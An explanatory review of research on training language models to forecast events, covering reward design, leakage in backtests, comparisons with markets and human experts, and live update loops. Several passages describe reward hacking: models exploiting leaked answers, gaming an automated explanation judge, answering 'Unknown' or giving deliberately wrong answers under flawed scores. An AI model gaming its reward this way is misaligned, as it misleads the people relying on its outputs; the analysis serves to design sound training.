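In a 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1. They started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and later added about 100,000 synthetic questions that a program had written and answered. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw each question once, in chronological order. Repeated passes led to severe overfitting, because the model had already learned how the questions turned out.

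The test used 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The team removed questions whose headlines appeared to reveal later information.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
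| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward and does not divide by σ. Its lead over o1, a much larger model, was statistically significant, while the lead of GRPO without division was not. ReMax scored 0.199 when trained on the first 10,000 questions, without combining forecasts. Using more data and combining seven forecasts improved the score to 0.190, but the results do not show how much each change contributed. The market still scored much better, although training had closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market price.

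Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting on every test question. For each question, they bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, and added one cent per trade for costs. Bets based on the ReMax model's forecasts made $52 on purchases of $433, and those based on o1's made $39. Almost all of the ReMax profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. A model's forecasts can therefore contain information that the market price does not reflect, even when they are less accurate than the market overall.

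Under standard GRPO, which includes the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. A lower share is not necessarily better, since some events really are almost certain, but standard GRPO also produced plain errors. For example, when the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning put the probability at "almost zero" and its forecast was 0.000.

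Removing the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence and others break down into fragments. The Brier reward depends only on the final number, so it doesn't penalize garbled reasoning if the number is good. Without the division, unusually large rewards and penalties also influence the updates more, which can make training less stable.

Turtel and colleagues responded by adding an automatic scorer that deducted reward for out-of-place foreign text, nonsense and missing explanations, and could add a bonus for a good explanation. They also limited answer length and set a rule for stopping training early. With these measures and the larger dataset, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and garbled text became less common but did not disappear.

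Ye and colleagues prove that penalties for bad formatting leave the best forecasting strategy unchanged as long as that strategy can follow the format rules. A bonus for good explanations is riskier because it brings back an automated judge, and the model can learn to write whatever that judge scores highly.

### Log score or Brier score

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but they can produce different models because training is limited and they weight mistakes differently. If an event happens, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by only 0.018, while the log scores differ by 2.3. The log score therefore pushes a model much harder to distinguish unlikely events from very unlikely ones, but it also means a few confident misses can dominate an update.

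Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five strictly proper scores as rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved questions about news events, without dividing by σ, and tested it on 965 others. The log and Brier rewards both lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to about 0.165. The log reward gave better calibration, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.057, while the Brier reward gave a slightly better AUROC.

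The AUROC difference disappeared when the team trained each version three times. The log reward still produced better calibration on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier reward. This advantage is uncertain, however, because the log reward's ECE ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 across its three runs, and its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

A strictly proper score can still train a model poorly. Beta(8,8), one of the five, gives most of its weight to errors near 50%. Training with it reduced ECE only from 0.110 to 0.095 and produced the worst Brier score of the five trained versions, 0.173. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many of the best forecasts were probably well below 50%, where Beta(8,8) has little effect.

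Mantic, writing for Thinking Machines, reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, which may keep any single question from having too much influence.

Anyone who trains on the log score has to limit its penalty. One way is to count any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens. Ye and colleagues show that this makes the score improper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance would do better to say 0%, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and the score is slightly better if it doesn't. Restricting the forecast itself to between 0.1% and 99.9% avoids this, because saying 0% then scores the same as saying 0.1%.

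### Outcomes or market prices

The trainer also has to decide whether to compare the forecast with the outcome or with a market price. A market price is available sooner and is much less noisy. Xu and colleagues say that using prices reduces variance but adds bias, because prices can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes.

As a rough comparison, if an event has a 70% chance of happening, its outcome has an average squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of that probability, the same as the expected Brier score of an honest forecast. A market price that is off by five percentage points has a squared error of 0.0025. Matching that accuracy would require averaging the outcomes of 84 independent events with the same chance. But if the market makes the same mistake on every similar question, correcting it requires more outcomes rather than more prices.

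Levy argued for prices, partly because the model had learned nothing useful from coin-flip labels in the arithmetic test. One of the first two coin-flip runs ended near the format-only result and the other near the true-answer result, so Levy ran more and found a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

The division by σ, which Levy later regretted using, may also explain the poor result. If the correct answer is 40, the coin-flip label is 0 more often than it is 100, and the divided reward pushes the model's answer below 40, towards 0. True answers do not vary in this way, so the division does little harm when the model trains on them, which biased the test against coin-flip labels.

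Levy also trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the outcomes of real questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. They ended up answering 50% to every question, which gave a Brier score of 0.25. Levy blamed noise in the outcomes, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the 14-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues learned from outcomes without collapsing. The division does not readily explain the result either, since it normally pushes forecasts away from 50%. The models may have found too little useful evidence, as they could make only five look-ups per question.

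Training on prices worked better. Levy took the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket, gave the models short news summaries and rewarded them for matching the current price. Levy measured performance by negative cross-entropy, which works like the log score but with the market's probability in place of the outcome. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.661 to −0.415. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters finished at −0.305 and −0.406, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62.

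These figures measure agreement with the market, not success in predicting events. Levy trained the small models to match market prices, and Claude had no such training, so the comparison does not show which forecasts events better. Larger models did no better than small ones after training, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. One summary misreported events around a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, and the model answered 100% when the market price was below 1%.

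A model can also learn to copy prices that appear in its evidence. Levy later found exact or nearly exact prices in 8 of the project's 1,024 summaries, too few to explain the gap between the trained models and Claude.

Even when the model doesn't copy prices, training on them penalizes every disagreement with the market, including those where the model is right. The simulated profits in the 2025 study came from these correct disagreements. Prices are therefore most useful for bringing a weak forecaster closer to the market's accuracy, and much less useful for making a forecaster more accurate than the market.

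A trainer can also combine the two, as *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) does for company takeovers, with GPT-4o as the forecaster. When a deal is announced, the training target gives 30% weight to the market's estimate a week later and 70% to the eventual outcome. The market's weight falls to zero as the deal nears its end. If the market put the chance of a bad outcome at 10% and the deal then turns out badly, the first target is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 100% = 73%. The model still learns from the outcome, but the target does not train it to be certain of something that looked unlikely at the time.

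### Rewarding only the right answer

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of stated confidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, answering yes earns 0.7 on average whether the model states 51%, 70% or 99% confidence. This reward can teach a model to choose better answers, but it gives the model no reason to state useful probabilities, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) warns that it can encourage guessing.

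On open-ended questions, such as who will win an election, the reward has to depend on both the model's answer and its stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a Brier term to the reward for a correct answer. If the model states confidence q, the total reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. When an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gets more reward by finding a likelier answer and by stating its probability accurately. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) also combines accuracy with a form of the Brier score to train forecasters.

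Using the log score in this combination can reward deliberately wrong answers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with 0% confidence, earns 0. The Brier term removes this incentive because the best answer, given with 50% confidence, then earns 0.25 on average, while the wrong one still earns 0.

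### Which reward to use

The table compares the options, assuming the trainer leaves out the division by σ. Before a long training run, a trainer can repeat Bereket and Leskovec's simulated test with the planned reward and check that forecasts settle at the true rates.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main risk | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compare with the outcome** | Can correct the market's mistakes | Noisy and slow to arrive | Thousands of resolved questions |
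| **Compare with the market price** | Little noise and no wait for resolution | Passes on the market's errors and discourages justified disagreement | Few resolved questions but active markets |
| **Brier score** | Limits the effect of any one question | Barely separates 1% from 0.1% | Default for most yes-or-no questions |
| **Log score** | Separates unlikely from very unlikely events, and may calibrate better | A few confident misses can dominate training | Rare events, with forecasts kept away from 0% and 100% |
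| **Right or wrong** | Simple, and works for open-ended answers | Ignores stated confidence | Only with a Brier term, if anyone will use the probabilities |

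## Training on past questions and measuring the gain

Training needs thousands of resolved questions, and waiting for new ones is slow, so most groups use questions that have already resolved. They ask about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest material in its original training data, because the model does not yet know how those events turned out. If a model's knowledge ends in mid-2024, a trainer working in 2026 can ask it whether something will happen by March 2025, show it only news from before the forecast date, and score the answer at once.

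Measuring how much the model has improved is harder. Leakage during training or testing can raise its score on past questions without making it better at forecasting. The four experiments below all report substantial gains, but none combines a strict split in time with a comparison against market prices and a large live test.

### Writing and resolving questions automatically

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues generate yes-or-no questions from a large collection of dated news articles. They pick a forecast date, hide everything published after it, and ask about what will happen next. Because the wording draws only on earlier news, it cannot reveal the answer.

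The predictor, the model being trained, sees only articles published by the forecast date. The resolver is a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Turtel and colleagues keep the resolver's weights fixed and drop any question it cannot settle with high confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to 30 January 2025 and tested it on 793 questions with forecast dates from 1 February 2025 onwards. The process that generated the training questions also generated 500 of the test questions, and people on Metaculus wrote the other 293.

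| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat an untrained model seven times its size. But before training it was barely better than saying 50% every time, and some of the improvement may have come from learning how rarely the events in such questions happen. About 70% of the questions on the main Metaculus site resolve no, according to Metaculus. If the same was true of these 293 questions, always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which alone would account for more than half of the improvement. If only 23% had resolved yes, always forecasting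 23% would have scored 0.177, slightly better than the trained model. Turtel and colleagues do not compare their model with a constant forecast or a market price, so we can't tell from the table how much the model learned about individual events.

The dates also make some leakage possible. Some forecasts looked several weeks ahead, so the last training questions may have resolved after the first test forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, by Chandak, Goel and colleagues, notes that Qwen3 has no official knowledge cutoff. When asked, the models usually answer October 2023 or June 2024, but their developer released them in April 2025. Some of the events they were asked to forecast may therefore have been in their original training data.

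### A seven-point gain with overlapping dates

Mantic's experiment, published by Thinking Machines, began with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The model trained on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen before a given date. Mantic's research agents gathered and summarized evidence on each question in advance. The model read the summary and described several scenarios, giving each a weight and a range of likely dates. A tool then combined the scenarios into a probability that the event would happen before the given date.

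Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, held in the second quarter of 2025. It used the Metaculus baseline score, a rescaled log score. If the forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a correct forecast of 100% scores 100. The last column below converts each average score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the forecasts gave to the actual outcome.

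| Forecaster | Baseline score | Typical probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always saying 18.8% | 22.3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 38.6 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 45.8 | 69% |

The constant forecast of 18.8% is the share of equivalent questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament. The untrained model already scored much better than that forecast, so this gain is unlikely to have come mostly from learning the base rate. After training, the model scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models that Mantic tested.

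Mantic also trained a version without the research summaries or the scenario tool. It gained only three points and never reached the score that the untrained model had with them. For an operator with a weak research system, improving the research may therefore help more than training the model.

The trained model was also useful in combination with others. The best average of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to make similar forecasts, so combining them helped little. The trained model's errors were more independent. Mantic appears to have chosen this mix using the test questions, which would make the combination look more accurate than it would be on new questions.

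The main weakness is that Mantic's model trained on events from up to six months after the test tournament ended. The tournament ended in June 2025, but the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. Mantic compared its model only with models whose knowledge cutoffs were before the tournament began.

Training could have helped the model by exposing it to information that a forecaster in April 2025 could not have had. A research summary for a question from November might mention how a court case ended in May, and training could reinforce reasoning that relied on that fact. The model could also have learned broader patterns, such as how often governments carried out their threats in 2025.

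If the model had simply absorbed answers from the training outcomes, the version without research should have improved about as much as the version with it. It didn't, which is some evidence against that explanation. Answers could still have leaked through the summaries. Mantic could test for this by retraining the model only on questions that resolved before April 2025.

### Removing the answers from 52,000 questions

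Yes-or-no questions give noisy feedback because bad reasoning often leads to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained their model, OpenForecaster 8B, mainly on open-ended questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, nearly 745,000 in total. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. It then picked the best remaining question from each article. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer. The second model rewrote those passages, and a text search removed any questions that still contained the answer. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained, about 7% of the original total.

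Chandak and colleagues tested how much this cleaning mattered. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Once they removed the leaked answers, training improved the model's forecasting, and 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than 30,000 with only the leaks removed. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the work, presents this as its central finding.

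Even a cleaned question can contain a hint, because the model that wrote it had read about the outcome. Chandak and colleagues give the forecaster only articles published at least a month before the resolution date. In mid-June 2025, the forecaster would have learned from the question about Ukraine that the country was about to get a new prime minister. Future-as-Label avoids this problem by writing its questions from news published before the outcome.

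Chandak and colleagues also had to adjust the reward. When they used only their version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the questions. Under that score, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, scores only 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" scores 0. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the guess's average score to 0.11. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

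### How well OpenForecaster did

The main test used 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that supplied no training questions. All the training questions came from articles published by April. OpenForecaster 8B beat gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size, on the Brier score. It also got more answers right than the much larger Qwen3-235B, although some other large models were slightly more accurate.

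It did worse on yes-or-no questions. On a set of 449 from Metaculus, it beat several larger models, including DeepSeek R1, but gpt-oss-120b was clearly better. In a smaller experiment, training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts, so Chandak and colleagues added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training set. The training questions should resemble the ones users will ask.

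Chandak and colleagues separate training data from test data by date much more cleanly than Mantic does, with one flaw. They chose the reward and other settings using 207 questions from July 2025, in the middle of the test period, instead of settling the design before that period began. The model did not train on the answers to those questions, so the effect is probably small.

The model's scores fell gradually from May to August. The news it received always stopped a month before the resolution date, so the news was no older in August than in May. The scores may have fallen because the model's background knowledge was going out of date, although the August figure is based on only 47 questions.

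### Benefits beyond forecasting

The main evidence that forecasting practice helps with other tasks is that OpenForecaster also became better calibrated on three tests unrelated to future events. These were SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). Chandak and colleagues gave the model no news articles for these tests. They suggest using the better calibration to reduce invented answers, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with less than 10% confidence.

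This would be valuable in a deployed model, since users rarely know which of its answers to trust. But the result doesn't show that learning about events caused the improvement. The reward trains the model to state its confidence accurately on every question, so training on ordinary quiz questions with the same reward might have worked just as well, but Chandak and colleagues did not make that comparison.

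They also tested whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other on questions about events up to 2028. They used ten checks, such as whether the probability that two things both happen exceeds the probability that either one happens, which it should not. They measured the contradictions in two ways. The arbitrage measure is based on how much a bettor could be certain to win by exploiting the contradictions. The frequentist measure compares the contradictions with the noise expected from a forecaster whose answers vary a little. Lower scores are better on both measures.

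| Check | Arbitrage, before → after | Frequentist, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two events both happening | 0.016 → 0.004 | 0.063 → 0.037 |
| One event implying another | 0.010 → 0.003 | 0.048 → 0.029 |
| Same question in other words | 0.030 → 0.020 | 0.157 → 0.131 |
| At least one of two events happening | 0.022 → 0.019 | 0.094 → 0.120 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.043 → 0.063 | 0.198 → 0.271 |
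| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 → 0.026 | 0.172 → 0.165 |

Nine of the ten checks improved on the arbitrage measure and seven on the frequentist one. The average improvements were 15% and 4%. The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, which do not match its detailed results.

Consistency under negation got worse on both measures. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but after training they were further from that total. The model may have learned that most yes-or-no questions resolve no, and so given low probabilities to both versions. An operator can easily check for this by asking each question both ways.

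### Letting the model search the past

A model trained on fixed summaries cannot learn how to look for evidence. In a 2025 thesis that relied on short summaries and a few look-ups, Levy found that improvement plateaued at a level that depended on how much information the summaries contained. In 2026, Levy trained DeepSeek V3.1 with tools that returned only information available on the forecast date. The model could search news and old versions of Wikipedia, open archived web pages, and consult search-trend and financial data.

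Levy tested the model on 100 randomly chosen questions from the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. The developer had released the model before the first question opened, and nearly all the training questions had resolved by then. Levy reports that the trained model clearly beat much larger closed models that used the same tools, and that its score was still improving when training stopped.

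A test on 100 questions can confirm a large gain but is too small to rank similar forecasters. Under the upper bound on luck described earlier, two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.2 can end up about 0.04 apart in average Brier score over 100 questions by chance. An improvement of 0.068, as in Future-as-Label, would stand out, but a lead of 0.02 over a rival could easily be luck. Levy also tested many stages of training on the same 100 questions, so the best-scoring stage probably benefited from some luck.

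In March 2026, Levy entered one version of the model in live Metaculus competitions, where it won a few hundred dollars. This suggests that at least some of its skill carried over to open questions, though Levy says it was still behind the best AI systems. The model also forecast better with ordinary live tools than with date-limited tools, so a backtest can underestimate live performance as well as overestimate it.

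### How to judge a claimed gain

The dates are the easiest thing to check. The last training question should resolve before the first test forecast is made, and the developer should fix every setting before looking at the test period. Using different questions for training and testing isn't enough, because one event can affect many questions.

The next step is to look for leaks. An evaluator can give the untrained model questions without any news and compare its accuracy on events before and after its stated training cutoff. If it does as well on the later events, its training data probably included some of them. The evaluator should also read a sample of the retrieved articles. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly archives instead of search engines because publishers update articles after the date shown and later events can affect the ranking of search results. Leaks matter even more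 in training than in testing, since a model can learn to exploit them.

A gain over the untrained model is weak evidence of forecasting skill if that model was poor. The trained model should also beat a constant forecast based on earlier questions, and its score should be compared with that of the market price at the time of each forecast. Turtel and colleagues made the market comparison in their 2025 Polymarket study and found that the market scored much better than the model.

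| Experiment | Order of training and test | Main comparisons | Live test of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | In order, but some outcomes may overlap | Untrained models | None reported |
| Mantic | Training continues six months past the test | Base rate and leading models | None reported |
| OpenForecaster 8B | In order, but settings chosen during the test period | Larger models | None reported |
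| Levy, 2026 | In order, apart from a few questions | Larger models | One month, with small winnings |

The last step is a live test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, for example, each question stayed open to the AI systems (bots) for only 90 minutes, and the bots could not see the human experts' forecasts. Metaculus chose the team of ten bots for its comparison with the human experts by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

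### Where AI forecasters stand against experts

By late 2026, teams of the best bots were forecasting about as well as teams of professional forecasters in live tests. In the newest comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the ten Metaculus professionals were ahead by only 0.26 points per question. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability, so the bots' score of −0.26 means they gave the outcome about 0.3% less probability than the professionals did.

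| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These results do not prove that the two sides are equal. In spring 2026, for example, the teams shared 99 questions, and Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval at −4.87 to 2.37. Four of the ten individual professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

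Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. In August, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted AI systems in five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported the first AI win in a seasonal Cup.

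The evidence from ForecastBench is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. An earlier update from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, says that the original superforecasters and the latest models had answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human results are not updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn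 2026.

Market prices are still harder to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined ForecastBench questions on which forecasters received the current market price. As of 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given. No forecaster had beaten it after Dominus adjusted for the number of forecasters tested, although the superforecasters and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, came close.

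Most of this progress does not show that training on outcomes works. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who replied to a survey after the spring tournament all used recent general-purpose GPT-5 models, and Metaculus found that bots were gaining more than before from elaborate research systems. Some specially trained models do have live results. Torchcast, a developer whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July, combines its own trained models with commercial ones. Lightning Rod (2026), the company behind Future-as-Label, reports that its small Foresight model performed strongly alongside much larger systems and superforecasters. Neither result separates the effect of training from that of the rest of the system. Separating them would take a live test of the same model before and after training, with the same research tools and questions.

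## Updating a model from live predictions

In a live loop, a model forecasts open questions and the system trains it when the outcomes arrive. This rules out leaked answers, but some outcomes arrive late or never, and nobody can repeat the research later under the same conditions. Two systems published in 2026, FutureWorld and EvoForesight, ran such a loop, and their forecasts improved as it ran. Neither shows how much of the improvement comes from learning which events happened. No widely used model is publicly known to update its weights this way.

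### The daily procedure

In Han and colleagues' FutureWorld system, the model forecasts 500 questions at 20:00. The system fetches the outcomes at 20:30 the next day and gives every stored rollout a reward equal to its negative Brier score, or −1 if the rollout contains no valid probability. GRPO compares the four rewards for each question, and the system updates the weights in one pass and saves a copy of the new model.

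The update trains the model only on the text it wrote, including its search queries, and not on the text the search tool returned. The model can therefore learn what to search for as well as how to interpret the results.

### What eight days of training changed

Han and colleagues ran the loop for eight days on three small open models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With the usual share of outcomes missing, about 320 questions a day reach the training step, or roughly 2,600 questions and 10,300 rollouts per model over the eight days. They then gave every saved copy the same new questions on the same day.

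Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while the Brier score and ECE fell. The copies from day eight also beat the untrained models in most subject areas. Han and colleagues plot these changes with 95% confidence bands but do not state their size. If about 320 of the test questions resolved, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Testing every copy on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but small daily gains would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

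Testing on a single day is a further weakness. Han and colleagues also run a daily benchmark of leading commercial and open models, and every model scored much worse on the third of four days. They attribute such swings to changes in the mix of questions, since markets close and sports events cluster at weekends.

The untrained models took the same test as the trained ones, so easier questions or a quieter news day cannot explain the gain. Running both for several more days would show whether the lead lasts when the questions change, but would not rule out the simpler explanation that the trained models learned to finish with a valid probability. In testing, Han and colleagues score an invalid answer as a 50% forecast, so a model can improve its Brier score by making fewer formatting mistakes, without forecasting any better. Testing a copy trained only to format its answers, like the one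 in Levy's arithmetic experiment, would separate the two effects.

The fall in ECE is slightly surprising. Han and colleagues say that GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which usually means dividing by σ, and dividing by σ made forecasts overconfident in other experiments. Eight days may have been too short for overconfidence to appear, or the small models may have been so poorly calibrated at first that almost any training helped.

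### Saving the evidence before the answer appears

Training works better when a model can attempt the same question many times, but once an event is over, a web search returns the answer. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoForesight, which solves this problem by splitting the forecaster into two teams of agents.

While the question is open, one agent on the search team breaks it into parts, another searches the web, and a third judges the quality of the results. The system stores everything they find. The prediction team then reads this stored evidence and gives a probability, with no access to the web. After the event resolves, the system can rerun the prediction team on the same evidence as often as training requires without revealing the answer.

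Each day, a program reads 125 websites and writes questions about events due to resolve the next day. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, later looks up the outcomes.

The disadvantage of the split is that the search team's weights are never trained. The reward is also crude, because it depends only on whether the answer given the highest probability was right, not on how confident the forecast was. If every attempt at a question favours the same answer, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

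Chen and colleagues report that this training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 percentage points for each of two models. On a test of 250 questions, that would be about three more correct answers. The score for numerical forecasts, which is better when a range is narrow and contains the true value, improved by 0.31 for one model and 0.38 for the other. This gain is hard to interpret because the published reward has no term for the width of a range. The models may have stopped giving a few wildly wrong ranges, which can dominate an average score.

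### What weights and memory each contributed

Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler form of weight learning, fine-tuning a model on its own successful forecasts. Separately, they built a library of written skills that the agents read before working on a question. The table shows both methods.

| Measure (lower is better) | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, fine-tuned weights | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.630 | – |
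| Brier score, skill library | 0.135 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| Error of numerical ranges, fine-tuned weights | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Average percentage error, skill library | 2.80% | 2.40% | 2.32% | 2.28% |

The fine-tuning used 600 examples in the first round and 1,000 in the second. The skill library drew on 88, then 186, then 262 records of the agents' work. The starting scores are so far apart that the two sets of results cannot show which method helps more.

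The skill library is built from reviews of agents' work, not from outcomes, although the larger system does collect outcomes. A language model grades each agent's work against a checklist. Chen and colleagues deliberately hide the outcome from the grader because a good forecast can turn out wrong. Another step turns the graded records into skills, each written at four levels, from a specific procedure to a general principle. The improvement from 0.135 to 0.122 is therefore evidence that reviewing an agent's reasoning helps, and an operator could get that improvement without waiting for any question to resolve.

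Skills mainly changed how the agents searched. On questions built from a fixed template, the agents made 18 tool calls per question, down from 32, with no loss of accuracy. On more varied questions, they searched slightly more, and their average error fell from 3.40% to 2.31%. Weight training could only change how the prediction team used the evidence it received.

Most of the benefit from skills came early, and the first 88 records produced more than half of the improvement in the Brier score. Chen and colleagues suggest updating the skills every round and saving the weight updates, which take more compute, for occasional longer runs. This is a sensible way to save compute, provided that someone removes skills that have stopped working.

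### A first place that is hard to attribute

EvoForesight's forecaster led FutureX, a weekly benchmark of upcoming events, for three weeks in a row in August and September 2026, and was still near the top in the fourth. Chen and colleagues report a rating improvement of up to 195%. That figure matches the gap between first and second place in one week, when the ratings were 1.15 and 0.39. The ratings come from head-to-head results and have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. The two systems' average scores were 53.59 and 51.71.

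The ranking does not show how much the training helped. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, the forecaster also had the highest rating with each of four underlying models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders presumably could not train those two closed models in this way, so the forecaster's lead with them probably comes from its skills and how it organizes the research.

### Building harder questions from past failures

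EvoForesight also uses outcomes to choose new questions. It sorts resolved questions into categories, such as market prices or changing rankings, and calculates how often the forecaster's top answer was wrong in each. It then writes instructions for producing more questions like those in the categories with the highest error rates. For a women's weightlifting final, for example, the ordinary question was who would win gold, and the harder version was what the winner's total would be in kilograms.

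The same forecaster got 60% of the ordinary questions right and 53% of the harder ones. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.68, so the harder questions were still partly predictable, and its confidence still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the harder questions gave a Brier score 1.6% lower than fine-tuning on the ordinary ones.

That is a small gain for a method with some risk. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a category can have a high error rate because its events depend on chance. The system would then collect the questions whose outcomes are least useful for training. It also looks only for wrong answers, so it would not detect a badly overconfident forecaster in a category where the top answer is usually right, such as one that gives that answer a probability of 99% when it should give 70%. An operator who trains on selected failures should keep testing the model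 on an ordinary mix of questions.

### What delay does to learning

The most obvious drawback of delay is fewer rounds of learning. A loop on one-day questions can make about 90 updates before a loop on three-month questions receives its first full set of outcomes. Developers who only adjust prompts have the same problem. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) notes that a change made today shows its effect in a live tournament only after a few months, when the news, the questions and the competing bots are all different.

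Delay also makes stored rollouts stale. GRPO's clip range often prevents it from reinforcing a token once the token's probability exceeds 1.2 times what it was when the model made the forecast. If other updates have already raised that probability from 50% to 65%, the ratio is 1.3, and a good outcome cannot raise the probability further. After months of updates, many tokens could be past the limit, and the model would then learn little from forecasts that took months to resolve.

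In FutureWorld, the rollouts are only one update old when the system trains on them. The model makes each evening's forecasts at 20:00, and at 20:30 the system starts training on the previous evening's batch.

### How missing outcomes bias a model

FutureWorld discards questions that have no answer at collection time. Waiting one more evening would have cut the discarded share from 35.65% to 20%. Discarding questions does more harm when yes and no answers go missing at different rates than when questions are lost at random, which would only slow training.

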